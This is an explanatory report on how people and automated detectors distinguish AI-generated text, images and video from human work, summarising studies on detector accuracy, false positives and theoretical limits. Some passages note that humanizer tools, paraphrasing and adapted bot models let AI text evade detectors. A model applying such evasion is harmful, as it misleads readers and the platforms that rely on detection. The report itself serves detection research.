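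Among posts that wrongly called an item AI-generated, 31% also accused a party or group of using AI more broadly. This wider distrust makes it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The partisan errors in the political image experiment suggest that the politician's own supporters would be most willing to believe the denial.

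Suspicion has also grown on r/RealOrAI. Elmas compared the community's collective verdict with the true answer for 285 items whose origin the submitters knew. The community was right 72.3% of the time. It called 55 of the 166 real items AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI items. Its sensitivity was about 1.27, the same as in the political image experiment, and it leaned slightly less towards "AI". Over roughly a year, the odds of calling a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. The community also seemed to get better at identifying AI items, but its overall accuracy did not change significantly, so its members probably became more suspicious without becoming more skilled. However, submitters post these items as a challenge and may choose real photographs that look odd, so ordinary photographs would probably be mistaken for AI less often.

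Exposure to AI content may contribute to people's suspicion of real videos. In a 100-person experiment in *seeing is not believing*, people who first watched clearly labelled AI videos had more doubts about the real videos that followed. Some people doubt real videos even without such exposure. In an experiment on altered videos in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some viewers of the unaltered version also said that it had been digitally altered.

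### AI-generated video

*Sure Enough to Share?* comes closest to testing people on what they see in a short-video feed. In November 2025, 973 US adults watched clips of everyday scenes, such as someone making avocado toast or a hurricane filmed through a car windscreen. OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney generated half the clips. The others were real footage of the same topics from sources such as TikTok, YouTube and news sites. Participants showed no clear bias towards calling clips real or AI-generated, and their average sensitivity was 0.66, about half that in the political image experiment.

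In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used newer generators, including Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine 1.0, to make clips of one person speaking. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged these clips alongside older kinds of deepfake.

Two other tests had similar results. In the smaller one, *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people historical, cinematic and nature clips. Runway's *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026, is less independent because it reports a test of the company's own Gen-4.5 model, with 1,043 people.

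| Study | Generators | AI clips judged correctly | Real clips judged correctly | All clips called AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| *Sure Enough to Share?* | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Runway | Gen-4.5 | 56% | 58% | 49% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Seven, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0 | 53% | 76% | 38% |

Half of the clips in each test were AI-generated, so a figure below 50% in the last column means viewers leaned towards "real". The lean towards "AI" in the political image experiment therefore does not hold generally. Sarfraz and colleagues report that viewers tend to assume clips are synthetic, but their figures show this only for real nature footage, about half of which viewers took for AI.

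People recognise clips from some of the newest generators far more often than clips from others. Shykula and colleagues' volunteers recognised 77% of the clips by Grok Imagine 1.0, 48% of those by Veo 3.1, and only 25% of those that Lightricks' LTX 2.3 had animated from a still image. They also called 24% of real clips fake, so they could not tell the LTX clips from real footage. They were not simply bad at spotting fakes, since they recognised 74.5% of those in a collection of face swaps and animated faces. In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, animated stills from an earlier LTX model were the easiest to spot, at 79%. The two studies used different kinds of scene, but the improvement in the generator probably explains much of the gap.

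Runway reports that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell its videos from real ones. It counted participants as reliable if they got at least 15 of 20 clips right, and 9.5% did. If everyone had exactly the average accuracy of 57%, about 8% would reach that score by luck. The result therefore confirms that the average viewer has little ability to spot these videos, but provides little evidence of how many people are better at it. Runway also has an interest in showing that its videos look real.

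None of these four studies covers generators released after March 2026, and none took place in a real feed. As in the text experiments, participants knew to look for AI, which probably helped them. On the other hand, three of the four studies removed the sound, which had often obviously mismatched the picture in the AI clips for *Sure Enough to Share?*. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 40 people, viewers' eye movements depended on whether they believed a clip was real, not on whether it actually was. As with text, direct comparison is easier. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably picked out the AI clip when they saw it alongside a real one.

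Many people overrate their ability to recognise AI video. In a November 2025 Verasight survey, *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans*, 71% of 1,000 US adults were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise it. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, participants' average predicted score almost matched their average actual score, but individual predictions were poor. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the top quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Some of the gap between predicted and actual scores is unavoidable, because luck affects who comes top or bottom in a test of only 18 clips.

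Overconfidence may also affect what people share. Overconfident participants were more willing to share clips they thought were real and less willing to share clips they thought were AI-generated.

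## How automated text detectors work

Text detectors give a text a score and compare it with a threshold. They differ mainly in how they compute the score. Several early detectors used the probabilities that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, assigns to each word. Leading commercial detectors are now trained classifiers, which learn from large numbers of texts labelled as human or AI. Watermark detection works only if the company that runs the generator hides a signal in the text while generating it.

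### Word probabilities and perplexity

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A detector can use a model to run the same calculation on text from any source, such as a LinkedIn post, and get the probability of each token that actually came next.

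Perplexity summarises these probabilities for the whole text. Its logarithm is the average negative log-probability of the L tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125, the log-perplexity is about 1.21 and the perplexity about 3.4. This is equivalent to choosing among about 3.4 equally likely tokens each time.

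Generators favour probable tokens, so AI text tends to have lower perplexity than human text. The simplest perplexity-based detector flags any text that scores below a threshold. Researchers call such methods "zero-shot" because they need no training examples. The detector can misclassify human text that is very predictable and AI text that is not.

### DetectGPT and Binoculars

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares each text with slightly altered versions of itself. A generator tends to produce text near a peak in its own probabilities, so most small changes make the text less probable. People don't choose words by those probabilities, so a small change to a human text may raise or lower its probability.

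DetectGPT first blanks out random two-word spans until about 15% of the words are gone, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. It repeats this to get many altered versions, 100 in the main experiments. The suspected generator then supplies the log-probability of the original and of each version:

score = log p(original) − average log p(altered versions)

If the original has a log-probability of −200 and the altered versions average −212, the score is 12. DetectGPT divides this by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities and flags the text if the result is above a threshold.

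*DetectGPT* achieved an AUC of 0.95 on news articles by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. Its AUC was only 0.79 on Wikipedia-style passages by the same model. The method was also slow, because it had to score a hundred rewritten versions of each post, and it worked best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which ChatGPT did not provide. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) removed the rewriting step by comparing each token in the text with alternatives a model might have produced at that point.

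*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) addresses another weakness of perplexity, known there as the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer is predictable given the request. But a detector is given only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an improbable combination, so the text has high perplexity and looks human.

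Binoculars corrects for this with two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity

The numerator measures how improbable the actual tokens are according to Falcon-7B-Instruct. The denominator measures how improbable Falcon-7B's own predictions at each point in the text are, on average, according to Falcon-7B-Instruct. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so much of its effect cancels out. Human word choices usually differ from Falcon-7B-Instruct's predictions more than Falcon-7B's predictions do, so human text usually has a higher ratio.

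GPT-4's paragraph about "Dr. Capy Cosmos" had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and AI text. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so the detector correctly flagged it as AI-generated.

Hans and colleagues report that the Binoculars detector caught over 90% of ChatGPT samples with a false positive rate of 0.01%. It did much worse in *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026), which tested it on 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) from two small models that anyone can download. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human passages, it caught 59% of the AI ones. This doesn't refute the original figure, because the passages were short and the generators different, but it does show that the figure is a poor guide to performance on other text.

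DetectGPT and Binoculars now serve mostly as baselines for newer detectors. In PAN, a 2025 detection contest, Binoculars scored 86.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and the true positive rate. The winner, a language model trained further on labelled examples, scored 98.9.

### Classifiers trained on human and AI texts

To train a classifier, developers start with human texts, usually written before ChatGPT's release. They ask one or more models to write a counterpart to each text, on the same topic and at a similar length. Without this pairing, a classifier trained on human restaurant reviews and AI essays could seem accurate just by recognising restaurant reviews. During training, the software adjusts the classifier until AI texts get high scores and human texts get low ones. The classifier then gives any new text a score, typically from 0 to 1.

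Some classifiers use measurements of the text, such as average sentence length or the variety of words. Others are built on an existing language model and take the raw text as input, so they can also learn from individual words. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, a difference that none of the study's 14 style measurements captured.

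Any difference between the human and AI training texts can affect the score, even if it has little to do with AI. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* with classifiers that use 30 measurements of each text. They trained four types of classifier on PAN, which contains essays, news and fiction, and separately on COLING, a wider mix that includes Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers.

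The best classifier trained on PAN texts had an F1 score of 97 on other texts from PAN, although it wrongly flagged 6% of the human-written ones as AI-generated. Its score fell to 77 on texts from COLING. The score of another classifier trained on PAN fell from 97 to 67.

Even a score of 77 on COLING is no better than a program would get by flagging every text, since about 63% of the test texts were AI-generated. The best classifier trained on COLING scored about 80 on it. It caught 98% of the AI texts but also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%). Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that training on COLING's more varied texts may produce classifiers that transfer better, because the classifiers trained on it scored 78 to 83 on PAN. But flagging every text in PAN would score about 78.

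Pudasaini and colleagues also tested the best classifier from each collection on text from three models released after both collections were complete.

| Generator | AI texts missed by the PAN classifier | AI texts missed by the COLING classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

Neither classifier worked well on all three. This test included no human texts, so the COLING classifier may have missed few GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek texts partly because it flags almost any text as AI-generated.

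The researchers calculated how much each measurement contributed to the classifiers' scores. The PAN classifier relied most on the variety of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The COLING classifier relied most on the number of paragraphs. The AI texts it caught and the human texts it wrongly flagged both had a median of one paragraph, while the human texts it correctly passed had a median of 17. Paragraph breaks depend on the website and on how someone collected the text, so a human post could get a high score just because it has only one paragraph.

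These were simple classifiers. Classifiers built on language models can perform better on text unlike their training data. Thai and colleagues excluded one type of text (emails from the energy company Enron) and one generator (Llama 3.3) from the training data for EditLens. Its F1 score, averaged over human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts, fell from 90.4 to 86.6 on the emails and to 85.0 on text from Llama 3.3. Combining classifiers may also help. Pudasaini and colleagues pooled the outputs of their four PAN classifiers and raised the average F1 score on a third collection from 64 to 95.

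### Asking a chatbot to judge

Anyone can paste a post into a chatbot and ask whether AI wrote it. The chatbot returns a verdict, often with reasons or a percentage. A program can do the same for thousands of posts and flag those above a chosen percentage.

A chatbot asked whether a post is AI-generated normally has no record of what it wrote for other users, let alone what other companies' models wrote. It produces an answer such as "85% likely to be AI" the same way it produces any other text, by predicting tokens, and nobody has checked that 85% of the posts given that answer are AI-made. The answer may also change with the wording of the question, and the reasons the chatbot gives may sound convincing even if they didn't produce the verdict.

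Many trained classifiers are also built on language models, but their developers train them on thousands of labelled examples to give the right answer. Someone who wants to use an ordinary chatbot as a detector would at least have to ask it the same question about posts of known origin and count its errors.

### How EditLens grades AI editing

Most classifiers learn from texts written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, so their scores for AI-assisted text are hard to interpret. Thai and colleagues, three of whom work for the detector company Pangram, designed EditLens to estimate how much AI has changed a text.

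In one study, researchers had language models edit human-written texts, each with one of 303 instructions, such as "Fix any mistakes" or "Make it more descriptive". They then used two measures of how much each edited version differed from the original. One measure converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and calculates the distance between them. A distance under 0.03 counted as no meaningful AI editing, and one above 0.15 as full AI generation. Three people compared pairs of edited texts and agreed moderately well with these measures about which text AI had changed more.

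The measured distances served as the correct answers during training. EditLens itself sees only the finished text, because nobody reading a post has the author's first draft. It assigns a probability to each of four classes, from 0 (human-written) to 3 (AI-generated). As Wu and colleagues describe it, the score is the expected class divided by 3. For class probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4:

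score = (0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.4) ÷ 3 = 2.0 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67

The original paper uses the midpoint of each class's distance range instead of the class number. This changes the scale of the scores but not the ranking of the texts.

The score doesn't measure the share of words that AI wrote or the probability that AI wrote the post. A text that EditLens puts in class 2 with certainty also scores 0.67, despite having very different class probabilities from the example. A score of 0.5 could mean moderate editing, or that EditLens considers "entirely human" and "entirely AI" equally likely.

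The same score can also result from different kinds of editing. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates AI editing word by word and measures separately how much of a text AI has edited and how heavily. A light polish of a whole post and a complete rewrite of one paragraph can have the same total. These totals rank texts in nearly the same order as EditLens, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.94, so an EditLens score probably can't distinguish the two cases.

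In Thai and colleagues' tests, the best version of EditLens correctly sorted 90% of texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated, compared with 75% for the commercial detector GPTZero. EditLens also seems to respond specifically to AI editing. One round of AI editing raised the average score of human-written texts by 0.38 but lowered that of AI-generated texts by 0.05. When human experts edited AI-generated texts, the score fell in 89% of cases.

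However, the scale can shift on other kinds of text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores above 0.63 as AI-generated, and scores in between as AI-edited. Wu and colleagues ran a smaller version of EditLens on LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT and found an average score of 0.39, which would count as AI-edited by those cut-offs. Posts from 2025 and 2026 averaged 0.50. The increase suggests that AI writing has spread on LinkedIn, but a score of 0.4 for a single post is not evidence that AI edited it.

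### Error rates of commercial detectors

Detector companies publish their own accuracy figures, usually from private data. The economist Brian Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* that "everyone is claiming to be the best in town". *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and RoBERTa, an open detector trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model.

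They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote one AI counterpart to each text. The ranges below span the different types of text, and the ranges for missed AI texts also span the four models.

| Text | Error | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts and CVs, about 790–970 words | Human texts flagged | 0% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.5% | 53–69% |
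| | AI texts missed | 0% | 0–0.6% | 0–3.2% | 0.5–22% |
| Blogs and news, about 200–460 words | Human texts flagged | 0–0.1% | 0–0.3% | 0.5–1.0% | 65–78% |
| | AI texts missed | 0–1.0% | 0–2.1% | 0–4.5% | 6–29% |
| Reviews, about 80–130 words | Human texts flagged | 0.5–0.8% | 1.7–2.2% | 1.0–2.4% | 31–52% |
| | AI texts missed | 0–2.0% | 0–4.5% | 0.5–7.0% | 17–51% |
| Texts under 50 words | Human texts flagged | 0–2.5% | Not compared | 0–3.3% | 29–49% |
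| | AI texts missed | 0–22% | Not compared | 0–44% | 0–44% |

The commercial detectors made few errors on long texts and more on short ones. OriginalityAI rejected some of the shortest texts, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that comparison. For texts under 50 words, the highest miss rates were on news items, but there seem to have been only nine of these per model, so Pangram's 22% miss rate probably represents two texts. On other types of text under 50 words, Pangram missed at most 7% and GPTZero at most 20%.

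RoBERTa's results are weak evidence about open detectors in general, because it was trained on text from a generator six years older than those in the test. The comparison also did not include EditLens, which anyone can download.

Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of human-written Amazon reviews as AI-generated, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4%. If only 1% of reviews were AI-generated, about 67% of Pangram's flags would be correct, compared with 29% of GPTZero's. These figures are rough because the sample had only 200 human-written reviews, so Pangram's 0.5% represents a single review.

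The table also gives best-case results, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and type of text that gave the largest difference between the true and false positive rates on the test texts themselves. Customers can't do this because they don't know which of their texts are AI-generated. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human texts and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI texts, depending on the model. OriginalityAI flagged only 0.1% of the human texts but missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4. Its best threshold for novels was 0.003, so many AI-written novel excerpts must have scored far below 0.5.

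Jabarian and Imas suggest that users first decide what false positive rate they can accept and then compare how much AI text each detector misses within that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of the AI texts from any of the four models, while OriginalityAI missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of them because its scores were nearly all-or-nothing, and even the strictest setting that still flagged anything had a false positive rate of 0.7%. With a limit of 1%, GPTZero missed 0.2% to 2.9%.

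StealthGPT is a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. After it rewrote the AI texts, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the type of text and the AI model, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

Few company claims can be checked directly against these results. According to Pudasaini and colleagues, Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, reports a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents and below 4% for single sentences. Jabarian and Imas did not test Turnitin, but their results suggest that detectors can achieve a rate below 1% on documents of a few hundred words, although only Pangram did so on reviews.

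Pangram's near-perfect results may not hold for every kind of text. The human texts came from public collections that detector companies may have trained on, and Thai and colleagues used Amazon reviews to train EditLens. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested detectors on 19 sets of AI-written documents. Pangram 4, a newer version, caught 97.3% on average, and a small version of EditLens caught 81.8%. Pangram 4 caught only 76% of one set of AI-written peer reviews and 78.5% of 200 humanized texts, while EditLens caught none of the humanized texts. *IdeaLens* also introduces a competing detector, ProseLens, which had the highest average at 98.9%.

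### Text watermarks

A watermark changes how the generator chooses its words. In a common design, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and the rest before each new token, then slightly favours green tokens. The lists change with each token, so readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a 200-token text without the watermark should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in a million texts. The detector's score is this number of standard deviations, so its false positive rate can be calculated without testing it on human texts. A short post has too few tokens for a clear result.

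Watermark detection works only if the generator applied the watermark and the detector has the matching key. Janga and Zhan ran a green-list test on human text and on AI text from models that don't use a green-list watermark, and it flagged both at the same rate. A negative result therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text, which may have come from a different company's chatbot or a downloaded model with no watermark. Paraphrasing can also remove the signal, because it replaces the tokens that carried it. Image watermarks depend on the generator in the same way.

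### Whether detection must fail as models improve

Language models learn by imitating human text, which raises the possibility that they will eventually imitate it too well for any detector. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues put this in mathematical form. They used the total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if AI and human texts have exactly the same distribution and 1 if no text could come from both. For any detector, however good:

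AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUC is 0.68. As TV approaches 0, the limit approaches 0.5, or guessing.

In reply, Chakraborty and colleagues pointed out that this limit applies to a single sample, and that more samples make even a small difference detectable. Suppose that AI uses a certain construction in 55% of sentences and people use it in 50%. In ten sentences, the expected counts are 5.5 and 5, and chance easily hides the difference. In 1,000 sentences, they are 550 and 500, about three standard deviations apart. As long as TV is above 0, a detector with enough text from the same source can tell whether that source is AI or human.

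Both results can be true, because the disagreement is largely about how much text a detector needs and whether it will have that much. Janga and Zhan derived a formula for the length of text needed by detectors that average a score over all tokens. This length is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the average human and AI scores per token, so halving the difference quadruples the length. For a simple detector based on token probabilities, they estimate that catching 80% of AI texts with a 5% false positive rate would take about 1,100 tokens, or more than 800 words, a length few social media posts reach.

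Pooling several posts from one account would give a detector more text, and Chakraborty and colleagues' result treats each whole text, rather than each token, as a sample. But it assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same source. That assumption fails if an account holder writes some posts herself and generates others with AI, and pooling her posts would not show which ones were AI-generated.

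It is also unclear whether better models write more like people. Mitchell and colleagues found that DetectGPT still had a high AUC on the largest models available to them, and suggested that TV may not shrink as models grow. One possible reason is that developers train chatbots to give answers that human raters prefer, which can move their style away from ordinary human writing. Pangram 4's average of 97% in 2026 suggests that much AI text remains easy to detect when nobody tries to disguise it. The 2023 limit may matter more for text disguised by humanizers, since training a program to evade detectors directly rewards reducing the difference from human writing.

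## How text detectors perform on social media posts

The best commercial detectors make few mistakes on articles of several hundred words, but most social media posts are much shorter and less formal. On short posts, the free detectors that researchers usually test often do little better than guessing. Detectors trained on social media text can do far better, though mainly on posts that resemble their training data.

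### Why a short post gives little evidence

Many detectors score each token and average the results. A few odd words hardly change the average for a long article, but they can change it a lot for a ten-word reply. Scores for short human texts therefore vary more, and more of them cross a fixed threshold by chance.

Janga and Zhan worked out the size of this effect when someone sets a threshold on texts of n₀ tokens and then uses it on texts of n tokens. If human texts have the same average score at every length:

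false positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here z is the distance between the threshold and the average human score at the original length, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts has a z of about 2.33. The same threshold flags 5% of human texts half as long and 12% of those a quarter as long.

Binoculars flagged more human text as AI-generated when passages were shorter. Janga and Zhan set its threshold to flag about 5% of human passages of 200 tokens, and it then flagged 17% of those with 50 tokens and 29% of those with ten. By contrast, a simpler detector that uses only the average token probability flagged just 1% of ten-token human passages. It gave short passages more human-like scores, probably because the opening words of any text are hard to predict. Because of these scores, it also misses nearly all short AI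 passages.

Setting a separate threshold for each text length keeps the false positive rate near 5%, but most short AI texts still go undetected. The last column of the table below applies Binoculars' results to a feed in which 10% of posts are AI-generated.

| Length of passage | AI passages Binoculars caught | Precision in a feed with 10% AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens (about 7 words) | 10.5% | 19% |
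| 50 tokens (about 38 words) | 21.6% | 32% |
| 100 tokens (about 75 words) | 29.3% | 39% |
| 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 59.1% | 57% |

These passages were the openings of Wikipedia articles, news stories and Amazon reviews, along with AI counterparts from two small models, so results on social media posts may differ. The right threshold also depends on the kind of text. At 50 tokens, the simpler detector flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of human-written news passages at the same threshold.

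### Detectors that decline to answer

Janga and Zhan argue that a detector should sometimes return "insufficient evidence at this length" instead of a verdict. Before using the detector, its operator tests it on AI texts of each length and chooses the minimum share of them it must catch. If even the upper end of the confidence interval for the share caught is below that minimum, the detector gives no verdict on texts of that length.

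They applied this rule to three detectors at six text lengths from 10 to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 80%, none of the detectors returned a verdict at any length. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars returned verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. With a minimum of 30%, all three returned verdicts at 200 tokens, but none did at shorter lengths.

The main argument for declining to judge short texts is that users can't see how little evidence a verdict rests on. Binoculars caught 13% of 20-token AI passages, so it would label the other 87% human. Users would learn almost nothing from a "human" label on a short reply, but might well believe it. Declining also leaves the false positive rate unchanged for the texts that do get a verdict, because the rule depends on a text's length, not its score.

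However, the rule withholds a verdict even when a short post contains an obvious giveaway, such as a chatbot's introductory sentence that someone forgot to delete. It is also based only on how much AI text a detector catches. A detector that caught 20% of short AI posts and wrongly flagged one human post in 10,000 would have a precision above 99% in a feed with 10% AI posts, but under a 30% minimum it would give no verdict. An operator who mostly wants to avoid false accusations could set a minimum for precision instead.

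Pangram already applies a cruder version of this rule, leaving posts under 50 words out of its social media statistics.

### Detectors trained on social media posts

A classifier needs less text if it finds a larger difference per token between human and AI writing, and training it on posts seems to help it do so. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, published in June 2026, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues collected conversations in 17 languages from 36 Reddit communities and Telegram channels. They had two open models write replies in place of real users, imitating each user's interests and style. They then trained classifiers on messages from some users and tested them on messages from others.

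One study's best classifier had an AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.681 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.665 for Binoculars, neither of which was trained on social media posts.

| Messages tested | Trained classifier | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 characters | 0.920 | 0.620 | 0.615 |
| 50–150 characters | 0.976 | 0.673 | 0.671 |
| Over 150 characters | 0.990 | 0.781 | 0.780 |
| Reddit | 0.980 | 0.672 | 0.655 |
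| Telegram | 0.954 | 0.694 | 0.679 |
| By Gemma (8 billion parameters) | 0.978 | 0.737 | 0.727 |
| By Qwen (235 billion parameters) | 0.961 | 0.629 | 0.607 |

Text length affected the performance of all three detectors. The platform made little difference, some of which may be due to Reddit's longer messages. Text from the larger generator was harder to detect, especially for the two untrained detectors. The trained classifier's AUC was between 0.93 and 0.98 in 16 of the languages, but only 0.73 in Chinese.

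The classifier did much worse on posts by real bots. Its AUC fell to 0.714 on single posts from Fox8-23, a Twitter collection that includes accounts researchers had identified as AI-powered because some of their posts revealed it. OSM-Det, a detector that other researchers had trained on social media text, fell further, from 0.999 on the dataset associated with its training to 0.620 on Fox8-23. Near-perfect scores on familiar data evidently don't reliably predict performance on a real platform.

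Whole accounts were much easier to classify than single posts. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all the posts from each account, the same classifier's AUC rose to 0.972, and another of their classifiers reached 0.989. The second classifier needed only about 20 posts per account to reach roughly 0.97. This is good evidence that pooling posts works for bot-run accounts, but it doesn't show that pooling works for people who generate only some of their posts.

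Even the account-level result is probably optimistic, because the bots tested had revealed themselves, which makes them easier to catch, and they used models from 2023 or earlier. The researchers advise against automatically banning accounts based on such scores.

### Disaster posts and misleading clues

After an earthquake or a flood, emergency services may look for calls for help on social media, and AI-generated posts could send rescuers to the wrong place. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested whether detectors could filter such posts. They started with 3,000 human posts about nine disasters and created three more versions of each. In the first, a language model corrected only spelling, grammar and punctuation. In the second, a model wrote a new post from a list of the facts in the original, such as the location and the number of deaths. The third added a touch of fear, sadness,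 anger or hope to the second. The original and corrected posts counted as human, and the other two versions counted as AI.

One study ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with language models from five families and also asked chatbots directly who had written each post. These 14 detectors had AUCs from 0.402 to 0.517, and most were below 0.5, meaning that the AI posts tended to get more human-like scores than the human ones. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of human posts, the best detector caught 3.6% of the AI posts and flagged 5.5% of the human posts, so flagging posts at random would have worked better. That detector was a Qwen chatbot, and it apparently gained no useful advantage from the AI posts also coming from a Qwen model.

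With its standard threshold, OSM-Det flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones. Zhou and Zhan then retrained its final scoring layer on posts about other disasters. Its AUC rose from 0.521 to 0.817, and with a strict threshold it flagged 28.1% of AI posts and 1.7% of human ones.

Much of this improvement came from formatting. A simple classifier that used only a post's length and whether it contained a link, hashtag, user mention, retweet marker or long dash distinguished the original human posts from the factual AI posts with an AUC of 0.784. A version of the retrained detector scored 0.733 on the same comparison, but only 0.594 after the researchers removed the formatting differences. These differences came partly from how the researchers built the dataset, so a detector that relied on them could fail on posts from another source.

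Some posts are impossible for a detector to classify from the text alone. In 7% of the sets, the AI post was identical to the proofread human post. There are few ways to report an earthquake's size and death toll, for example, so a person and a model can easily produce the same post.

The test was deliberately hard, since the AI posts repeated the facts of human ones and the generator had been adapted to write in the style of disaster posts. Adapting a generator to a setting generally makes its text harder to detect, as does rewriting the text afterwards. The study also included no commercial detector. Still, it supports Zhou and Zhan's advice to check whether a report is true instead of relying on who or what wrote it. A filter that rejects AI text would let through a false rumour written by a person and block a call for help that a trapped resident had translated with a chatbot.

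### Replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

Short AI posts can carry a usable trace of their origin, according to *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), although CrisisFake might suggest otherwise. Nine open models wrote replies to real messages from X, Bluesky and Reddit, each time imitating the user who had actually answered. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the AI reply from the human one without seeing the message that prompted it. An earlier version of the paper, *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), describes the task as writing a single sentence, so the texts were very short.

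With the standard instructions, the classifier was right at least 87% of the time for every model and platform. Reddit replies were the easiest to detect and X replies generally the hardest. When the researchers adapted the models to seem more human, accuracy was still 70 to 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most of the models wrote longer replies than people did and used too many hashtags and mentions. Chatbot-style models were also less insulting than real users, and many models differed from people in how they expressed emotion. A model with 70 billion parameters was not consistently more human-like than models about a tenth of its size. Making replies harder to detect often moved their meaning further from what the real user had written, so a bot operator may have to choose between sounding human and saying what the imitated person would say.

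The classifier was trained on output from the same models it was tested on, an advantage a platform would not have. The results therefore show that short AI replies differ measurably from human ones, but not that an existing detector would identify them. The content of the replies was also less restricted than in CrisisFake, where the models had to repeat given facts, which left less room for tone and opinion that could reveal the text as AI-generated.

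An accuracy of 75% is also too low for labelling individual posts. If the classifier misjudged human and AI-made replies at the same rate, only a quarter of its flags would be correct in a feed where 10% of replies are AI-made. At 87% accuracy, about 43% of its flags would be correct.

### False flags on old posts

Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, measured false positives by running detectors on old posts, as Wu and colleagues did for LinkedIn. They set the cut-off at the start of 2019, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-2. The comments in their main results date from 2019, just after this cut-off, but AI-written comments were still so rare that practically every comment flagged as AI-written must be a false positive.

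The study tested research detectors on Reddit and YouTube comments longer than 50 tokens, because early trials had produced even more false positives on shorter ones. The Reddit comments came from three communities, one Democratic, one Republican and one Black, and the YouTube comments came from the channels of three American news networks.

| Comments from 2019 | RADAR | RAIDAR | Binoculars | Ghostbuster |
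|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic subreddit | 62.5% | 17.9% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| Republican subreddit | 40.0% | 11.2% | 14.6% | 18.1% |
| r/BlackPeopleTwitter | 72.9% | 8.7% | 21.4% | 12.5% |
| CNN on YouTube | 66.0% | 13.9% | Not given | 17.3% |
| MSNBC on YouTube | 69.2% | 16.9% | Not given | 21.4% |
| Fox News on YouTube | 65.6% | 14.8% | Not given | 18.6% |

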